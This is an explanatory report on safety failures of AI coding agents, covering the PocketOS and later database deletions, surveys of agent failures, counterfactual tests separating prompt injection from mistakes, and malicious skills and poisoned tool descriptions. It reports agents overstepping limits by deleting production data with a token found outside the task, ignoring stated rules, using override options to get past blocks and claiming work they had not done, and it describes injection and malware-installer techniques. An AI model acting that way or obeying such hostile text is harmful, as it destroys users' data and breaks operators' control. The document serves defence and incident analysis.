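
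1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, over 100 steps and 63% over a thousand. Keeping that chance below 1% over 100 steps would require an error rate of about 0.01% per step. Hu and colleagues apply the same formula to whole tasks. If each task has a 5% chance of an unsafe outcome, the chance of at least one such outcome in 50 tasks exceeds 92%.

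Independence is only an approximation, because real errors cluster. In an extreme case, one task in a thousand starts from the false assumption that the live database is a test copy, and every step of that task is harmful. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but only 0.1% of tasks go wrong. At the opposite extreme, no task contains more than one error, and the chance that a 100-step task goes wrong is 100 × 0.1%, or 10%, which is the maximum for any pattern of errors at this rate. So for a given error rate per step, assuming independence gives close to the highest possible task failure rate, but understates how bad the worst failures can be.

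The error rate doesn't stay constant either. Deleting a file is riskier than reading one. A first mistake can raise the risk of the next, especially if the agent tries to repair the damage, and in a long session the agent may lose track of an instruction from the start. But an agent that reads the result of each step sometimes notices an error and corrects it. The formula explains why an agent that almost never errs on a single step can still be unsafe on a long job, but estimating the risk of a particular job requires a measured error rate for that agent and that kind of work.

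### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those businesses depended on. The founder published an account a day later (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own within days (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

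The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where changes are tested before they go live, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request that deleted the production volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

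Secondary reports disagree about which credential the agent used, but the two first-hand accounts both describe a Railway API token stored on the user's machine, and both print the same request. The mismatched credential in staging prompted the agent to act, but neither account describes it as the credential used for the deletion.

The two sides disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens restricted to one workspace, or to one project and environment. This token had access to the whole account, the widest level, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Abdelwahab's list of token types settles part of the argument in Railway's favour, but apart from permissions designed for third-party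 apps, it includes no token that can only change domains. A project token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live site's data. Either way, the over-broad token was a configuration fault, and it led to a disaster because the agent went looking for it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such explanations afterwards from the text in its context and has no record of its own computation. The outline of events is better supported, since Railway confirms the token and the request. If the explanation is right, the case combines growing scope (from a credential problem to deleting storage) with misread state (a production volume taken for a staging one).

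The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a system for tracking versions of code, so the rule didn't strictly cover cloud storage, though any developer would have understood the intention. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and OpenClaw's developers give a similar warning about notes in memory.

Railway's design made the mistake worse. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the company's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out their requests. Crane, writing before the recovery, reported that the volume's backups had been deleted with it and that the newest usable copy was three months old. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars at businesses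 that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The data survived. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's update of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption and a lot of manual work, which is still serious damage for a staging task to cause.

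Both accounts come from interested parties. Crane blamed two suppliers and had contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab promotes Railway's own tools for agents in the post, and claims that the fixed set of tools in its MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can do plenty of harm with a permitted tool if it is wrong about what it is using the tool on.

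### Two later deletions

The next well-known case, in July 2026, is a purer example of misread state. A developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database to repair it. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma need a "shadow database", a scratch copy that the tool wipes at the start of every run. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the reset hit all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated set of instructions that didn't include them.

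The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and marks it as the developer's own report. Antipov's article also relies on the developer's Reddit post, so neither source independently confirms the event. But the mechanism is credible because Prisma's documentation warns users about this mistake.

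In September, another developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it allegedly followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to. Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written.

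If the account is accurate, the request was clear and the agent was trying to follow it. The agent had already completed ten similar jobs without trouble. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it could not restore the files because the deletion had also destroyed the contents and history saved in the project's local repository.

In both of these cases, the agent reportedly stopped and told the developer that it had broken something. This doesn't fit Abdelwahab's argument that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. But the damage was already done by the time the agent stopped, which is a reason to put more effort into what happens before a deletion than into how the agent behaves afterwards.

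### What users of coding agents report

Famous cases of agents deleting data are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues filed on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. The researchers also screened 68,816 academic papers and kept 185 about the safety of AI-generated code. They sorted both collections into 33 types of risk.

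| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 547 | Matching papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% | 2 |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 100 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Forgetting earlier context | 89 | 16.3% | 1 |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% | 0 |
| Copyright violation | 1 | 0.2% | 10 |

One incident can fall under several types, so the shares overlap. The researchers call the unsupported claims "deception" based on a pattern in the output and make no claim about intent.

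The gap between the last two columns is large, but the search kept only papers mainly about code generation, published from 2020 to the end of 2025. A zero therefore means that this literature was still studying programs that write code when people had begun using programs that also run it. It doesn't mean that nobody had studied destructive agents. Hu and colleagues, for instance, took ten of their cases from an existing benchmark of agents' planning.

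Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. People are more likely to report serious failures than minor ones, so these figures probably overstate how serious a typical failure is. The collection contains no successful runs, and the researchers say they can't estimate how often agents fail.

Over 65% of the incidents occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration, but that could simply reflect what people use coding agents for. Severity is a better comparison. In bug fixing, 65.1% of incidents were high or critical severity, as were 68.4% of those in setup, against less than half in documentation and optimisation. This fits the idea that write access makes mistakes more harmful, though differences in what people report could explain some of the gap.

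The most common contributing factor, in 244 incidents, was that the agent put the main task ahead of a constraint such as "do not modify the database". In 141, it treated a sensitive file like any other. The researchers inferred these causes from bug reports, which rarely include internal logs. They examined 15 incidents more closely and traced nine to the model and six to the program around it. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a better model would not prevent some of these failures.

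### Dry runs, undo windows and separate backups

In a dry run, a tool lists what it would do without doing it. Before emptying the exported-data folder, an agent could list the files it planned to delete, and a person who knew the team would spot the backups. Antipov's article recommends dry runs, along with separate test databases and read-only access by default.

Prisma's developers have taken the idea further in a newer version of their tool, Prisma 8. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that it plans a change by comparing two recorded versions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. Each planned change records the version it starts from, and the tool won't run the change if the database isn't at that version. This addresses misread state because the tool checks the database itself instead of relying on the agent's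 assumption about it.

Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a new version, but the argument about warnings is easy to check. Many tools block a dangerous command and then print the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to make the command succeed will often use that option. Madden therefore wants tools to remove the dangerous command and let users approve only the specific deletions on a list.

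The July case also shows a weakness of dry runs. The agent wiped the database while running a planning command whose name suggests that it only compares things. A preview is safe only if it can't write to anything that matters, and it does no good if nobody reads the result.

Reversible operations can limit the damage even when no one spots the mistake in advance. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway's API has held every deletion for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. Abdelwahab sums up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". It works for every kind of misoperation, but only if someone notices in time. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent set up a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a bill of about $2,400.

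Some actions cannot be undone. Once the invoice firm's customer file reaches the wrong inbox, the owner can only ask the recipient to delete it. The system has to delay such actions before they take effect, for example by holding outgoing mail with attachments for ten minutes.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't reach it. The git history in the September case was in the same project as the files, so it was lost with them. A copy on another disk would have been no safer if the agent's login could delete it too. The invoice firm could send a nightly copy to a service whose password isn't on the office computer, and would then lose at most a day's work. The owner should also restore from it once as a test, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

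All of this works better when the agent's reports are accurate. Al Hasan and Biswas want tools to tie each claim to evidence, such as a list of changed lines, so that "reverted" appears only when the file has changed back. Hu and colleagues tried a simpler fix after their agent claimed to summarise an empty document. They stored an instruction to put honesty before finishing the task, which substantially reduced this sort of deception. But such an instruction is only text, and an agent may fail to follow it, as happened with the rules at PocketOS.

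### When an agent should ask

When an agent may have misread the user's intent, the obvious remedy is to ask. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent has misunderstood, *L* is the loss if it acts on the misunderstanding, and *c* is the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose an interruption takes up two minutes of the invoice firm owner's time. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has picked the wrong supplier's folder, and moving the invoice later takes five minutes, the expected loss is half a minute, so the agent should file it without asking. If there is a 1% chance that a clean-up will delete the customer file, and rebuilding the file would take 40 hours, the expected loss is 24 minutes, so the agent should ask even though it is very probably right.

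Asking too often takes up time and also weakens the safeguard. An owner who gets thirty questions every morning will start approving them unread, including the one about the customer file, or she may turn the questions off. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report on PocketOS claims that many newer developers set their agents to confirm everything automatically. That is one person's impression, but the temptation is obvious, and approval prompts have the same problem whatever risk they guard against.

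The calculation also depends on the agent's estimate of *p*, which is least reliable when the agent has misread the state of the system. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a test copy has no reason to ask. Whether it asks should therefore depend on what the action could destroy as well as on how confident the agent is. A program outside the model can apply such a rule, for instance by requiring an answer before any deletion that touches more than a few files.

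An agent needs to ask its owner less often when its actions can be undone. If the deleted customer file would stay in a recycle bin for 48 hours and take ten minutes to find and restore, the expected loss from that 1% chance falls from 24 minutes to six seconds, provided someone notices in time. The agent can then delete the file without asking, which leaves the owner more attention for emails that can't be recalled.

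## How to tell an injected action from a mistaken one

One morning the invoice firm's owner finds that the agent has deleted the folder of last year's invoices. A PDF that arrived overnight may have contained hidden instructions to delete it. Or the overnight mail may have been harmless, and the agent may have misread her request the previous evening to "clear out the old invoices". She meant some duplicates in her downloads.

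An ordinary activity log would look the same whether the deletion was injected or mistaken: the agent opened the mailbox, read some documents and ran a delete command under the owner's login. Even if the mail contained hidden text, that text may not have caused the deletion, because current models resist most injected instructions. The agent could have ignored it and deleted the folder because of the request.

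### Running the task again without the instruction

A counterfactual test can separate the two explanations. An investigator restores the mailbox, the folder and the agent's memory to their earlier state, removes only the hidden instruction and gives the agent the same task again. If the agent no longer deletes the folder, the instruction caused the deletion. If it still deletes the folder, it misread the request.

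The investigator should remove only the instruction from the PDF. Removing the whole file would also take away the genuine supplier name and invoice number, and losing those might change the agent's behaviour.

Every copy of the instruction has to be removed, though, including traces in the agent's own writing. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) warn in *CausalArmor* that an agent that has already written out a justification for a malicious step may propose the step again after the injected text is gone. A note in memory could have the same effect. It is safest to restart from before the agent first read the text.

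Reading the transcript is quicker but much less reliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best language-model judge identified the step responsible for a failure about 14% of the time. Newer judges may do better, but a transcript shows only what happened, and the test depends on what would have happened otherwise. Asking the agent why it acted is no better, since a hijacked model can give a false, innocent-sounding reason.

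Shah's own tool reruns an agent from each step in turn, looking for the last step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. In one example, a support agent reads a customer's message containing an injected demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay, pays and writes a polite confirmation. The step the tool looks for here is the decision to pay, because the payment step only carries it out. The same test could settle the invoice firm's case. If the agent was already committed to the deletion before it opened any mail, the PDF can't have caused it.

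If the deletion happens even without the instruction, it could be one of several kinds of mistake. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. Another rerun with a request that names the downloads folder would show whether the vague wording mattered.

### Why one rerun is not enough

A language model can respond differently to the same text. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove deliberate randomness, because of arithmetic rounding and the way providers batch requests.

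Suppose the agent misreads this request 5% of the time, and did so on the morning of the deletion. A single rerun without the hidden text would end without a deletion 95% of the time, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the text caused the deletion. The investigator needs to compare *p*₁, the share of reruns that end in deletion when the hidden text is present, with *p*₀, the share when it is removed.

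If the agent deletes the folder in 30 of 50 unchanged reruns and in 2 of 50 without the instruction, *p*₁ is 60% and *p*₀ is 4%. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 46% to 72% and from 1% to 13%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The share of deletions due to the instruction is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.60 − 0.04) / 0.60, or about 93%,

assuming that the instruction never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened. This makes injection very likely in the real case, but doesn't prove it. If the counts were 30 and 28, the instruction would have made little difference.

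The unchanged reruns also check the method. If none ends in a deletion, the original deletion may have been a rare event, or the restored copy may lack something that mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily a copy can be incomplete. They restored saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Copies of the same state behaved identically in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference.

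The final result was the same in every case, so the flaw might not have misled anyone there. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published method for rerunning agents that includes a measured check of this kind. They want anyone who blames an agent's history to run the counterfactual and show how faithfully the restored copy reproduces the original.

### Defences that use the same comparison

Some defences make a similar comparison while the agent is working, before a tool call goes through. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the closest to the test above, reruns the agent with outside text rewritten to weaken any commands but keep the information. The rerun follows the same earlier steps as the original, so only the changed text can make a difference. Because wording varies at random, AttriGuard accepts a call if the rerun produces one with the same purpose, even if the two aren't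 identical. In the paper's tests, it stopped every fixed attack, reduced ordinary performance by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. Attacks tuned against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

Melon keeps the outside text and masks the user's request instead. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *MELON* that this cut the average success rate of four attacks on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 80% to 68%. They examined 66 attacks that got through on three models. Nearly three quarters achieved their goal through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare.

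CausalArmor measures how strongly each part of the context supports an action. For a part *X*, the support is

Δ(*X*) = log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without *X*),

which Kim and colleagues then adjust for the length of the output. Suppose the probability of deletion is 60% with everything in place, 4% without the PDF and 50% without the owner's request. Before the adjustment, the PDF's support is log(0.60/0.04), or 2.7, and the request's is log(0.60/0.50), or 0.18. That pattern suggests injection. With a misread request, removing the PDF would change little, while removing the request would make the deletion much less likely. Kim and colleagues add that weak support from the request isn't a sign of attack by itself, because an agent can also blunder into an action that nothing in its context strongly supports.

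### Hostile facts and innocent commands

The test is easiest to interpret when an attacker plants a command or when honest mail contains only data. But an attacker's text may contain no instruction, and honest mail may contain one, so there are four possible cases.

| | Text contains an instruction | Text contains only information |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile author | Hidden text tells the agent to delete the folder | An email falsely states that the folder is a duplicate and that the accountant has the originals |
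| Author not hostile | A supplier asks the firm's bookkeeper to "delete all earlier versions" | An honest invoice gives an amount and a date |

The top left is ordinary prompt injection, and a wrong deletion in the bottom right is misoperation. The other two are harder.

A false statement planted by an attacker defeats the basic test because there is no instruction to remove. The deletion still happens in the reruns, and the investigator concludes that the agent made a mistake. The investigator also needs to rerun the task with the false statement corrected. If the deletions stop, the false statement caused them. This isn't misoperation, because there is an attacker, but it doesn't quite fit the definition of injection either, because the agent was following its owner's request based on bad information. Wang and colleagues count attacks that corrupt an agent's reasoning through its surroundings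 as prompt injection. That is the better choice for measurement, since an attacker can refine the false statement and try again. But a defence that looks for commands won't help, and the agent would have to check the claim, for instance by asking the accountant.

An attacker can do less with false facts than with commands. He et al. describe a user who asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. Someone who controls the page can choose between Alice and Bob by changing its language, but needs something more like a command to get an email sent to Carol. A precise request therefore limits what an attacker can achieve with false facts much more than a vague one like "Clear out anything we no longer need."

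The test correctly identifies the supplier's innocent sentence as the cause of the action, but there was no attack. The case fits both definitions because the agent followed untrusted text beyond what its owner asked and also misread a situation with no attacker involved. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to separate commands from data "instruction boundary collapse". They class indirect prompt injection as a threat from outside adversaries, but the same fault can do harm when whoever wrote the text means well. Training an agent to ignore commands in its mail would help in both cases. The innocent case should be counted as misoperation because the supplier, unlike an attacker, won't keep rewording the sentence until the agent obeys it.

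Sometimes the agent should follow outside text. All nine of Melon's false alarms on GPT-4o involved users who had told the agent to carry out instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks, since nobody had checked the list. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, does not try to protect such tasks. If an attacker can add items to the list, an agent that follows them is still doing what its user asked, and the weak point is the user's decision to trust the list.

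Finding the cause of an action doesn't settle whether the user authorised it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 matched cases, such as a payment that the user wants to send to Alice. In one version the user supplies her account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a legitimate tool. The payment is identical in both. On a score rebuilt from CausalArmor's published description, the lookup made all 24 payments look more like attacks. With one of the two scoring models tested, the lookup changed the score by 1.18 on average, while switching the payment to an unauthorised recipient, Mallory, changed it by only 0.53.

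The invoice agent would run into this problem constantly, because every payment it records depends on figures from a stranger's PDF. An investigator has to ask both whether the outside text caused the action and whether the owner's request covered it. The investigator can't answer the second question by rerunning the agent, because the answer depends on what the owner asked for and had already approved.

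### Measuring attacks and measuring mistakes

An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The arithmetic is the same as for errors that add up over a long task, but the attacker chooses the number of attempts. If a developer cuts both the success rate of each attack and the rate of mistakes tenfold, the firm will suffer a tenth as many mistakes, but an attacker can get back to about a 63% chance of at least one success by sending 1,000 emails instead of 100.

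Real attempts aren't independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an early experiment that tested attacks with five different goals on an agent built on a 2024 Claude model. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost exactly 100%. The average combines attacks that work nearly every time with others that may hardly ever work, however often the attacker repeats them.

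An attacker may therefore gain little by resending a failed email word for word, but can gain a lot by changing it. When CAISI's testers designed new attacks for that model, the success rate in one test environment rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports a larger contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. A useful test of injection has to include the strongest attacks anyone can find and account for the number of tries.

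An attack can still have some chance of success even if every attempt in a test fails. Willison quotes an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic in which all 720 attempts on three Claude models failed in July 2026. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.4% here. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluation used only 72 scenarios, so its attempts were probably less informative than 720 independent ones. The result is still strong for the attacks tested, but it can't rule out that a better attack would succeed.

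Users don't search for the requests an agent is most likely to misunderstand, so misoperation is better measured as a failure rate over ordinary tasks, in the proportions people actually assign them. If 99% of the firm's tasks are filing, with a 0.1% failure rate, and 1% are clean-ups, with a 5% failure rate, the overall rate is about 0.15%. That is the right figure for forecasting the number of mistakes, though the owner should also weigh how serious each kind of mistake would be. It would be a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker could concentrate on the clean-ups.

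Testing an agent only with traps would overstate how careless it is in normal use, and testing it only with ordinary mail would understate its vulnerability to attack. Anthropic used separate tests before it made Claude Code's automatic approval mode the default on most plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes prompt-injection evaluations and a controlled study with 1,053 paid participants.

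### What an investigator needs to know

Li and colleagues argue that injection and misoperation are hard to tell apart afterwards without decision traces, which are records of what the agent saw, what it decided and whose authority it used. Without these records, an investigator can't run the counterfactual test, because they have no reliable starting point and don't know which text to remove.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out in more detail what developers should keep. Applied to the deleted folder, the two papers suggest roughly these records:

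| Record | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|
| All the text that reached the model, with the source of each part | Finding any hidden instruction and who sent it |
| Memory entries, with their dates and origins | Finding an instruction that arrived on an earlier day |
| Tool calls and results, in order | Finding when the agent became committed to the deletion |
| The login or token used, and any approvals | Checking what the owner had authorised |
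| Model version, settings and surrounding software | Rerunning the task under the same conditions |
| The mailbox and folder before and after | Restoring the starting point and measuring the loss |

An agent can easily lose the source of a piece of text when it summarises a long session. A supplier's claim that "the owner has agreed to this" can become a note that the owner agreed. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, warns that agents may then treat unverified claims as valid approvals. An investigator who reads only the summary could also wrongly conclude that the owner had authorised the deletion.

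In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything, a flaw known as EchoLeak that Microsoft has since fixed. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as untrusted, or had recognised this and complied anyway. They say investigators would need the activity logs, the history of changes to Copilot's defences and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

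Keeping complete logs conflicts with privacy, since they contain the owner's mail. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and holding complete ones for investigators for a limited time. They cite Anthropic's default of 30 days in 2025. If an instruction stayed in an agent's memory for two months before taking effect, the log of how it got there would already be gone. Li and colleagues add that an attacker's text can end up in the logs and distort them, so an investigator shouldn't assume everything in them is true.

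### Who is responsible

The research covers who can prevent a repeat more fully than who is legally liable. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into faults in the system's design, conditions in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent handled the task. A single injection can involve all three. The developer may have filtered input badly, the attacker planted the text, and the agent followed it. The developer can improve the filter, and the operator, here the firm's owner, can restrict what the agent reads.

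The counterfactual test also identifies more than one cause. If the agent had lacked permission to delete files, the folder would have survived whether the agent was hijacked or mistaken. The owner's decision to grant that permission is therefore a cause either way, and so is the developer's decision to let the agent delete a whole folder without confirmation.

Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide causal responsibility when a failure needs two things to go wrong together. Tested one at a time, each looks fully responsible, because fixing either would have prevented the failure. The Shapley value instead averages the effect of each over all the combinations in which it could occur. In a simulated failure of this kind, the two causes scored 0.44 and 0.45. If the hidden text worked only because the owner's request was vague, the text and the request would get similar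 shares. Those shares would be a poor measure of blame, since the attacker meant to destroy the folder and the owner was only careless.

When there was no attacker, responsibility lies with the developer, the operator or both, depending partly on what the operator chose. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that activity logs help after an incident because they tie an agent's behaviour to specific user choices. For example, a log could show that the operator turned off a confirmation prompt, or that the program never offered one.

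The parties that hold the evidence also have an interest in the outcome of an investigation. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find about their own systems. They point to a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which would have developers report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. With a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, many of the records are on the owner's computer, where an agent with broad access could delete them.

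## Malicious skills, plugins and tool servers

An attacker who publishes an extension is in a better position than one who emails the invoice firm and has to hope that the agent acts on the message. The owner installs the extension on purpose, and the agent may keep using it for months.

### What an extension brings with it

A skill is a folder of files. The main one, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description of when to use the skill, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent loads the full text only if the description suggests that the skill would help with the task (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026).

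*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers 31,132 skills from two public collections. Of these, 88.5% contain instructions but no code, and the rest include scripts, mostly in Python or shell.

The instructions are part of the trusted computing base because the agent uses them to decide how to do its job. Malicious instructions can lead it to do harm even when every tool works correctly. The scripts are also part of it because they run on the owner's computer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that installing a skill typically gives it the user's full privileges, with minimal checking. An MCP server's code may run on the publisher's machines instead. That keeps the code away from the owner's disk, but the publisher then receives whatever the agent sends to the tool.

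Extensions also need permissions. Koc and colleagues describe a skill, which they consider legitimate, that uses the login token of the user's desktop session to copy meeting notes to local files. The publisher is open about this, but the owner still has to trust the publisher to use the token for nothing else.

An extension's safety also depends on how people run it. One OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku players that could also take commands through Telegram and a channel on the local machine, without clear access control. Koc and colleagues attribute this to poor disclosure rather than malice. The design may be harmless on a computer that only one person can reach, but on a shared machine somebody else might be able to send commands.

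### Malware behind a fake requirement

In early February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the analysis, and a human researcher validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

A typical ClawHavoc skill looked like a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency tracker, with professional documentation. The "Prerequisites" section falsely listed a helper program as required. Windows users got a link to a keylogger in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Criminals rent this malware for $500 to $1,000 a month. Because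 users downloaded the malware through these links, the skill on ClawHub didn't need to contain it.

The attackers chose popular subjects. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The later finds included PDF tools, like the one the invoice firm was looking for.

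Instructions to install a fake requirement fooled people long before agents existed, but an agent that can run commands may do the installation itself, without a person seeing the command. Unit 42 describes skills from May 2026 that sent agents to a page with such instructions. The command runs under the owner's login whether the owner or the agent runs it.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 hidden malicious skills by the attacker's goal and classifies 34 as malicious installers. One skill posed as a coding assistant with a "driver package", and its malware ran during installation, before the user had given the agent any task.

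Other attackers put malicious code in the skill itself. Two of the six remaining skills in Koi's audit appeared to be working search tools for Polymarket, a prediction market. An extra command around line 180 of the code gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. A third skill, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

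Deleting a malicious skill may not end the attacker's access. According to Unit 42, some skills that posed as automatic updaters also created a scheduled task, which kept the attacker connected after the owner removed the skill.

### Harm from instructions alone

A publisher can also exploit an agent without malware or stolen passwords, which leaves an antivirus scanner little to detect. Unit 42 found a skill called money-radar that offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside site and always recommend them through affiliate links. A user would have taken these recommendations for neutral advice. Another skill, letssendit, instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before a token launch. The operator could then buy the token at the lowest price before giving the agents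 any.

Hostile skill instructions work for the same reason as prompt injection, since the model acts on text that an attacker wrote. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) accordingly classifies both hostile skill instructions and indirect injection as goal hijacking. But a skill has a different position in the system from indirectly injected text.

Owners install skills for the agent to follow, so a rule that it should ignore instructions in outside text, which works for email, would make skills useless. An installed skill also persists, and the program can load it whenever it seems relevant, while an attacker's email has to enter the context again each time or leave a note in memory. The agent also trusts a skill's text by default because the program presents it as guidance.

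This weakens defences that keep untrusted text from influencing decisions. In a design such as CaMeL, the planning model never receives the mail, but it needs descriptions of its tools. A hostile description could reach the one model the design protects.

A marketplace or an owner can inspect the text of a skill, plugin or tool before an agent uses it, which gives defenders an advantage they lack with email.

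Many attackers combine malware with hostile instructions. In *Technical Report*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk found malicious code in all 76 skills they confirmed as malicious, and prompt injection in 91% of them. They argue that the injected text gets the agent to accept code a person would reject. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that skills that stole data through code tended not to be the ones that manipulated the agent through instructions. The two teams studied different marketplaces, and Snyk's team counted any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which could include the text of a fake requirement.

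### Tests of hostile descriptions and guidance

MCP servers can also carry hostile instructions. In tool-description poisoning, an attacker puts an instruction in a tool's description, so the tool's code doesn't need to be malicious. For example, the attacker might add to a file reader's description that the agent must upload crash logs before each use. The next time someone asks for a summary of a document, the agent uploads the logs as well.

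Liu, Tang and colleagues benchmarked this attack in *When the Manual Lies* (May 2026). They wrote 32 poisoned descriptions and ran each one five times against eight models, always with a harmless user request, then checked the sandbox for traces of the attack, such as new files or outgoing data. The attack's average success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model also completed more than 90% of the users' own requests, so a victim would rarely have noticed a problem.

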